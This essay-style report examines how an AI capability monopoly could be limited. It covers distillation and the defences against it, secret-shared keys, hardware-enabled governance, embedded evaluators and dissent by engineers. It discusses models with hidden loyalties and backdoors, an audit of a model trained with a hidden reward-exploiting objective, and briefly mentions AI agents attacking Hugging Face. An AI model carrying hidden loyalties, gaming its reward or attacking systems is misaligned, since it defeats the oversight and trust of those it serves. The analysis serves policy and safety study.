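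MiniMax at least seems to have found the data valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central issue and points out that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini. To measure the benefit properly, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers.

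OpenAI describes a related experiment in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other learned only from what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the first copy usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of compute tested, and with less, the other copy did better.

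OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. That is a fair reading of the first result, but the second suggests that hiding the reasoning may hold followers back less than developers hope, because they can still train on ordinary answers. A developer can't hide those without losing its customers.

### What distillation leaves behind

The student has different weights from the teacher, so the follower needs a reasonably capable model of its own before it starts. It also needs compute to train the student and, if it uses reinforcement learning, to generate the student's practice attempts. Anthropic argues in defence of chip export controls that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips too.

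The student learns mainly the abilities the questions draw out. Millions of programming problems may make it much better at programming without making it as good as the teacher at biology. The follower also does not learn how the leader designed or trained the teacher, though it may be able to guess some of this.

The teacher's safeguards may not carry over to the student either. OpenAI warns that harmless programming answers can teach a student model skills that are also useful for attacks. The student's owner can then let people use those skills without the teacher's checks. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai extracted cyberattack skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply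 reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Most importantly for a monopoly, outsiders can't distil a model that its developer keeps for its own research.

### Stronger defences against distillation

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, trained software to recognise attempts to extract it and, as The Straits Times reports, banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI tested its own defences with automated attacks on the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer. The average success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, or from about one in two attempts to one in 500. For reasoning behind the current answer, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI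 Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

These improvements are large, but the companies measured them themselves. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic counted only the reasoning taken from its own platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers. They can also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, a practice that Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says is hard to stop. Distillers also keep the data they have already collected.

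The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid usage. It reports that its detection software wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate uses, but that could still be up to a million errors in a billion requests. Since 24 September, it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive but could also annoy innocent customers.

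Customers are less able to challenge a defence they cannot see. Anthropic estimated that a silent safeguard, which it later withdrew, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). But those organisations could have included the start-ups most likely to compete with Anthropic.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also begun to cooperate on detection, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. If one company bans a network of accounts, the others can look for the same network. This makes it harder for a distiller to switch between providers, but it doesn't protect open-weight models, whose owners have no accounts to ban.

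### Legal protection against copying

The major developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. A developer can sue a customer who breaks these terms, but *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) explains that someone who buys the answers from a third party may never have agreed to them. A foreign company with little property in the United States could also ignore an American judgment.

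Copyright offers limited help. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. Model outputs generally don't meet this requirement, so a rival can usually copy them without infringing the developer's copyright.

The same problem may affect the weights, since a training procedure produces them, but no court has settled this. The question matters because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that gives DRM its legal force, prohibits breaking technical locks only on copyrighted works. A developer could argue that the software around the weights is copyrighted even if the weights are not.

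Trade secret law suits the theft of closed weights much better, because the weights are valuable and the developer works to keep them secret. Answers sold to the public aren't secret, but Tiwari suggests that Compulife v. Newman might help developers protect them. The defendants there used a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, and that collecting quotes on such a scale could be improper. A court would have to extend this reasoning to cover distillation, and a paying customer who stayed within the provider's limits would have a stronger defence than the hacker did.

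The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to access information doesn't violate the act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The act therefore works well against break-ins but poorly against users who break the terms of a valid account. A user who returns under a false name after a ban is easier to prosecute.

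Tiwari wants Congress to write a narrow rule based on the method and scale of extraction. A broad rule would be awkward for AI developers, who defend their right to train on other people's books and articles. It could also harm new American competitors. Tom's Hardware cites a report that one of them, Thinking Machines, used outputs from other models, including one of Moonshot's, as early training data. Such companies could ask the models' owners for permission, but the owners might refuse to help a rival.

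In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctions against them. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a draft report by the House China Committee called for a centre where companies could share threat information and for penalties like those for industrial espionage.

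A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on 22 October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with the industry to define distillation attacks, and to develop voluntary standards for stopping them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for the standards. A shared definition would still be useful, because companies and courts need a way to tell distillation from ordinary heavy use.

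Congress has moved further on chips. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package. If these become law, they could also limit distillation by leaving Chinese developers with less compute to train student models.

### Keeping out rivals and thieves

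Better protection against copying lowers the catch-up rate, which makes a capability monopoly more likely. Suppose that one third of the followers' catching up in the simple lead model's starting case comes from distillation. If new defences stop 90% of that distillation, the catch-up rate falls from 0.125 to 0.0875 and the lead grows from four months to about 5.7. This change is modest, but if being ahead also makes the leader faster, it could make the lead grow without limit. The one-third share is invented, and the real share could be much smaller.

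Copy protection is also useful whoever wins the AI race. It helps keep a model that can break into well-protected systems away from criminal groups, and it gives defenders more time to prepare, as does the delay before open-weight models catch up.

Strong protection is easier to justify for a model's weights than for its answers. Distillation, which means training another model on those answers, helps several competitors, and also helps the public when those competitors release their own weights. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is more likely to be a state or a well-equipped criminal group, and would probably keep them secret. The theft would then end one actor's monopoly, but only a second actor, which nobody chose, would gain the capability.

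A single theft also has a limited effect on the race. A rival that steals the newest model may erase the leader's advantage at once. But in the starting case, the leader regains half of its four-month lead within about five and a half months, because it keeps improving its models faster than the thief does. The thief could stay closer if it has enough chips to speed up its own research with the stolen model.

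## Technical limits on the owner of a model

Copy protection stops outsiders from taking a model but leaves the owner free to use it however it likes. Some researchers want technical limits on owners as well, so that no chief executive or president acting alone could use the most capable AI to seize power. Under such limits, several parties might have to approve each large use of a model, chips might report or restrict what they do, and models might refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. Most of these limits are much less developed than the protections against theft. As of late 2026, no outside party is publicly known to hold a key that a leading developer needs to run its own model.

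### Approval by several parties

One way to require joint approval is to encrypt the model with a key that nobody holds alone. A method called secret sharing divides the key into, say, five shares, any three of which are enough to rebuild it. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone hides it in the curve

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

and gives the five holders its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of these points, so three holders can work out that f(0) is 7. Two holders could fit a curve to their points for any key at all, so they learn nothing. Real systems use much larger numbers and a slightly different arithmetic.

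For an AI model, the five holders might be the developer's board, an auditor, a court and agencies of two governments. The developer would tell them how many chips it wanted to use, for how long and why. If three agreed, they would send the key to chips with confidential computing, which would hide the weights from the operator. Approval could expire after a month.

The hardware can check that three holders approved and that the right software is running, but the holders have to judge the purpose themselves. They must also trust the developer to keep to that purpose and to have no unencrypted copy of the weights. It is hard to confirm that no such copy exists, because the developer trained the model and had the weights first. Requiring approval before training would help, but the lock would then have to be on the chips.

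The holders' independence matters more than their number. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure, independently of the others. The chance that at least three give in is about 6%. But if all five answer to the same president, pressure that works on one may work on all of them, and the chance could be close to 20%.

Splitting control of a key is established practice outside AI. The operators of the internet's domain name system need at least three of seven outside volunteers to unlock its master signing key. AI developers use a weaker version, and approval by outsiders is still a proposal. The security measures Anthropic announced in May 2025 included two-party authorisation for access to model weights. This makes it harder for one employee to misuse a model, but both parties can work for Anthropic, and the company can change the rule.

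### Chips that report or limit their work

Hardware-enabled governance means using AI chips to check or enforce rules about AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the most ambitious version, called FlexHEG. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor". This processor could confirm, for instance, that a training run had stayed below an agreed compute limit, without revealing the developer's data or methods. It could also enforce that limit or other rules.

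A chip can count calculations much more easily than it can detect their purpose, because planning a coup and planning a marketing campaign may produce much the same activity on the hardware. Chips are therefore better suited to limiting how much capability an owner can build or use without approval than to controlling what the owner does with it.

The important key is the one that authorises changes to the chips' rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes rules that people could update as technology and policy change. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the power to set them could go to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If the owner sets the rules, the chips can help it prove what it is doing, but they don't stop it from changing the rules later.

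Everyone would still have to trust the chip's design and the factory that made it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how rival states might establish that trust, for example by examining an existing design or developing a new one together. The states would also have to oversee production and keep track of older chips that lack the guarantees.

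Older chips are a serious gap. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every nine months and every new chip has the guarantees from now on, unprotected chips will make up only an eighth of capacity after 27 months. But if nobody retires them, they will still provide as much computing power as exists today, which is enough to train today's best models.

The full FlexHEG system is a proposal, but simpler mechanisms are closer to use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that report their location or measure the size of a job, and notes that hardware-based solutions don't always require a new chip design. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, called for exported advanced chips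 to verify their location. These measures mainly target smuggling and would do little to restrain an American company that uses its own chips at home.

### Models that refuse, and models with hidden loyalties

Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and at least one has extended this to its own requests. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 states that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If this worked, AI that replaced soldiers or officials would still refuse to help a leader seize power illegitimately, much as the people it replaced might have.

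The developer decides how to train the model, so it can train another version with different rules. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The public would have to trust that the people in charge are using a model with the published restrictions.

Refusal also depends on the model's judgement. A plot might involve thousands of ordinary tasks, such as drafting schedules and ordering supplies, and the model might be given only a few of them. In a disputed election, both sides may claim to be defending the law. A model that refuses too readily could obstruct a legitimate government during an emergency.

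A model may also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that someone has secretly built it to serve one person or group. For example, a model used by several government departments might work well for years but quietly favour its developer's chief executive whenever the stakes are high. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes such loyalties from simple backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase. A model with a sophisticated hidden loyalty would serve that person or group in many different situations, without needing such a phrase. *AI Integrity* is mainly about foreign adversaries, but a company's own leaders could also plant a loyalty, as *AI-Enabled Coups* warns.

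One defence is data auditing, which means looking for suspicious training data and keeping records of where all the data came from. If the owner is dishonest, an outsider would need to keep those records. *AI Integrity* calls its four proposed defences, including data auditing, "significantly underdeveloped" and doubts that market incentives alone will produce the necessary research.

A 2025 experiment by the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks and colleagues suggests that outside auditors need to do more than question a model. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score models' answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The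 experiment used a single model with a deliberately planted objective, so it doesn't show that auditors could find a loyalty that a capable owner had tried hard to hide.

### What has come of the promises on evaluators

Outside evaluators with access like an employee's could carry out such checks. Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 to embed such evaluators in their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model just before release is not enough, partly because serious dangers can arise while a company uses a model internally. A developer with a capability monopoly might never release its model.

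In the White House accord they signed later that month, six companies also promised independent evaluation, but the accord didn't specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

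On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations that would work with OpenAI on more limited terms.

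| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, with a team of six | No access to model architecture or customers' data |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Investigate over four months whether models subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI selects the staff it can freely speak to |
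| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review internal tests of models' behaviour over six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitor and debug models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz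 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI seems to be retreating from the September pledge.

The restriction on Transluce matters especially for a capability monopoly, because the public would learn nothing from Transluce's report about a model that OpenAI kept to itself. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but the committee's members are part of the organisation under review.

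METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can achieve even without full freedom to publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said publicly that it thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He also said that this work began well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

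Evaluators may hesitate to criticise a company that can decide whether to invite them back. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of discouraging future investigations influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Business ties can create a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with the company.

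As OpenAI describes its four evaluation assignments, none is to check whether the company's own leaders could misuse a model. Apollo Research, for example, is looking for models that secretly work against their developers. A model with a hidden loyalty to the chief executive would be working as the chief executive intended. Evaluators who can study the training data might still notice the loyalty, but they could only report it because they have no power to stop the model.

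### Whether the owner could remove the lock

A developer that installs its own lock can usually remove it. The table applies this test to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who installs it | Whether the same actor can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside key-holders | The developer, voluntarily or under a law | Yes, if it is voluntary and the developer can still obtain the weights |
| Limits built into chips | The chip maker, under rules set by the owner or by others | The owner can't easily do so, but whoever controls updates can |
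| Training to refuse | The developer | Yes, by training another version |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by contract | Yes, by ending the contract or not renewing it |

Of these, limits built into chips protect best against an owner, if someone else sets the rules. But the chip maker has to obey its own government, which could demand a version without the limits for itself. A law could make the other arrangements harder to abandon, but it would not bind a government willing to change or ignore it.

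A technical limit that a model's owner can remove is still useful if other people notice when the owner removes it. A company that dismissed its evaluators and stopped asking outside key-holders for approval would alert regulators, rivals and its own staff. The warning wouldn't prevent a monopoly by itself, but it could give them time to respond before the company's lead became too large.

### Whether the key-holders would have too much power

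Locks that an owner can't remove give power to whoever holds the keys, much as a supervised slowdown would give power to the supervisor. A thief or hostile state that obtained the keys might be able to shut down data centres. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would help hackers and hostile actors.

Supporters of hardware-enabled governance reply that several states or institutions could share the keys. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues more generally for applying the constitutional principles of separated powers and federalism to AI, with many centres of authority that check one another. It acknowledges that its proposals presuppose a liberal democracy. But a seizure of power might begin by taking over the institutions that hold the keys.

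Sharing the keys also involves a trade-off, because requiring more holders to approve a request makes abuse harder but obstruction easier. If any k of n holders can approve a request, then n − k + 1 of them can block it. With five holders and a threshold of three, it takes three to approve and three to block. If all five must agree, a corrupt majority can no longer unlock the model, but any one holder can stop everyone else from using it.

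When a request might help someone seize power, wrongly refusing it is usually safer than wrongly approving it. But a wrong refusal could be disastrous if the developer needed the model to stop an attack already under way. The rules could therefore set a high threshold for large training runs and a lower one for brief defensive uses, though the holders would still have to decide what counts as defence.

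Rival states would be unlikely to help one another seize power, which makes them attractive key-holders. But they would also have strong reasons to block one another's progress. The United States, whose companies lead, would give up the most by letting China hold a share of the key. It would probably agree only if it feared losing that lead or received similar control over Chinese models.

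## Engineers who can refuse, leave or leak

A capability monopoly needs people as well as chips. Engineers design the model, keep its training runs from failing and know methods that rivals would pay a great deal for. If engineers find the owner's plans intolerable, they can refuse to work on them, leave and take their knowledge elsewhere, or tell outsiders. Every developer already has this check, unlike key-holders or special chips.

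In the simple model of the lead, engineers who refuse to work lower the leader's speed, s. Those who join a follower or pass it secrets raise the catch-up rate, d. A warning to the public does not directly change either, but it may lead a regulator or rival to act.

### Refusal and protest

The largest staff revolt at an AI company put a chief executive back in charge. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, then signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left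 the board.

OpenAI's staff have real power, since they defeated the board that legally controlled the company in under a week. But they used that power to protect a leader from the only body that could dismiss him. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. A leader who wanted a monopoly could also pay staff in shares, which would give them a reason to want it.

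In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. However, Palantir took over work on Maven, so the programme continued, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Refusal might achieve more against a company with a monopoly on a capability, because the customer couldn't get the same thing from another company.

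Staff at rival companies have also tried to act together. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist similar pressure. OpenAI still made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

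A larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. An early copy has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 at the start of August. The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing such research.

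The letter's signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, therefore overstate it when they describe it as a call for the industry to slow down. Nobody threatened to stop work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, so the letter is weak evidence of whether staff would defy their managers.

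The letter had more effect on the companies than on the government. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the tools. Altman had been moving toward this position since the Hugging Face attack. He told a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sanger and Volz found "almost no substantive response" in Washington by mid-September.

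John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a more modest reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. It could also make later refusals easier, because an engineer with doubts will probably be less afraid to speak up if she knows that a thousand colleagues and competitors share them.

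### Leaving for a rival, or starting one

Departing staff have already created one frontier developer. Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. They wanted to build AI more carefully, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. Some of them had helped to create GPT-3, so they took experience that no paper contained. Three years later, their Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had long led Epoch AI's index.

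Leaving to start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did, would be harder now. A leading model cost millions of dollars to train when they started, and a new version now costs billions. A team that left a frontier company today would need very rich investors and a great many chips, and might come to depend on a cloud company that builds its own models. Departures still spread knowledge, but mostly among companies that are already large.

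Knowledge moves quickly between those companies. Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and to Thinking Machines in 2025. Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist of Meta's new AI group in July 2025, during a Meta hiring campaign. Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million, and a senior Meta executive replied that he was exaggerating how many people received such offers.

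Meta's new group released its first model, Muse Spark, about nine months after Meta set it up, but OpenAI and Anthropic have kept taking first place from each other since June 2026. So a company with plenty of money, chips and experienced recruits can take longer than nine months to reach the front. Recruits have to rebuild tools they took for granted in their old jobs, and some of what they know is useful only when they work with colleagues who stayed behind.

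Hiring can also help the leader, because a leader with high revenue can outbid a young rival for almost anyone. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines.

How freely an engineer can change jobs depends a good deal on where she works. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where most leading American developers are based, has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 it has treated them as void even if the employee signed them in another state. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year, while continuing to pay them during that time. The FTC tried to ban most non-competes across the United States in 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked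 the rule and the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

A one-year non-compete lasts longer than most leads at the frontier. By the time an engineer can join a rival, it may already have found the ideas she brings, so long non-competes could remove much of what followers gain by hiring.

Trade secret law applies in California too, but it restricts what people take with them more than where they work. California courts have rejected the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which lets an employer keep someone out of a job because she would inevitably use its secrets there, so the employer has to show that she took or used particular secrets. In the best-known case, Google's self-driving car company, Waymo, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left for a start-up that Uber soon bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski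 later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

AI developers have been involved in similar suits. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI, and the next month it sued OpenAI itself. In February 2026, a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI rather than by the people it hired, but she let xAI revise it. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking documents about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. The law punishes people who take files, but it lets engineers bring their general skill and experience to a competitor, and that experience is much of what the competitor gains by hiring them.

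### Warning outsiders

An engineer can also warn the public without giving away any secrets. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity by leaving. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his posts accusing Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 125 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

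Coxon's sacrifice made him more credible, although NDTV notes that he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about where the race would lead and had no hidden misconduct to expose. Amodei published his call to slow down a few days later. The timing doesn't show whether Coxon influenced him, because the Hugging Face attack and the July letter had already drawn wide attention to the subject.

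Someone who does know of misconduct may have more to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo, whose work on leads was the source of the correction in the simple model, refused to sign when he left that year, and thought this would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

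California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing covered employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

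The act would often not protect an engineer who discovered a plan to monopolise advanced AI. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a specialist in training models may not qualify. It covers reports of catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A secret model that could take over several industries might not fit any of them. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or other violation, but a company that gains its lead through research generally breaks no law. The act also doesn't protect people who go to the press.

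Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect more people, including contractors and former employees, and would cover dangers to national security as well as public safety. A companion bill followed in the House, and neither bill appears to have passed. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects almost anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, though this is little help if the government itself wants the monopoly.

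### The spies who helped to end the atomic monopoly

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented case of a monopolist's staff helping a rival to catch up. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on Soviet records and histories of the project to describe how they did it, and discusses what it implies for AI.

Theodore Hall, a communist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was the project's youngest physicist. In 1944, at 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. According to notes from the KGB's archives, he thought that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. Since nobody could take the weapon away from the other countries, he wanted the Soviet Union to keep up with their progress so that they couldn't blackmail it at a peace conference.

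More than fifty years later, Hall still defended himself by appealing to the balance of power, suggesting that the United States might otherwise have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. He also claimed that he had at first meant only to reveal that the project existed, but this is hard to believe because he reportedly wanted the Soviet Union to follow the experiments and construction. Hall did want to prevent an American monopoly, but he had also sided with the Soviet Union.

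Klaus Fuchs, the other especially important spy, was a German physicist who had fled to England because the Nazis were hunting him as a communist activist. Britain later sent him to work on the American project. In his confession, he described keeping one part of his mind for friendship with his colleagues and another for spying on them. He accepted money from the KGB at one point, but told his courier it was to prove his loyalty.

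Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, the most valuable information it received. A simpler atomic bomb fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, so that together they are large enough to sustain a chain reaction. The plutonium bomb instead uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it is dense enough. This is much harder to design, but it suited the Soviet Union because the Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the poorer ore that remained was good enough for producing plutonium. The leaked design therefore undermined the West's control of uranium.

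The second copy of the design was useful because the first might have been American disinformation, and the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to fear execution if their first test failed. Altogether the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods for separating uranium and plans of a factory. They made up less than 0.1% of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, though several held important positions.

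The American government also gave away a lot of information. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, a detailed official history of the project. Officials believed that citizens of a democracy should know about such an important weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to show tens of thousands of former workers what they could and couldn't discuss. The report left out the most sensitive technical details, but it revealed the scale of the effort and which methods were promising. Soviet managers used it as a checklist and as a textbook for their engineers, and knowing which route had worked saved them a lot of searching.

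The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway reports that, on the best estimates, it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so the spies saved it two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spying saved any time, since Soviet scientists checked and adapted everything they received, but he grants that it removed much uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds Holloway's figure believable, though it seems to be a judgement rather than a calculation. The essay argues that checking a design should normally be easier than inventing one. But Soviet scientists were already among the best in the world, and a country without such people could have done little with the same papers.

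It is unclear whether ending the monopoly sooner made the world safer. Hall thought he might have helped to prevent a nuclear war, but he may also have helped to start the Korean War. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he expected his own bomb to deter the Americans.

The project's managers failed to stop the spies partly because they had other priorities. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was very anxious to hide its cost from Congress. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies but distrusted each other. Many of the best physicists also sympathised with the Soviet Union, so stricter screening would have kept talented people out. Hall never went to prison. American intelligence identified him from decrypted Soviet cables, but he did not confess, and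 it didn't want to reveal in court that it could read the cables.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

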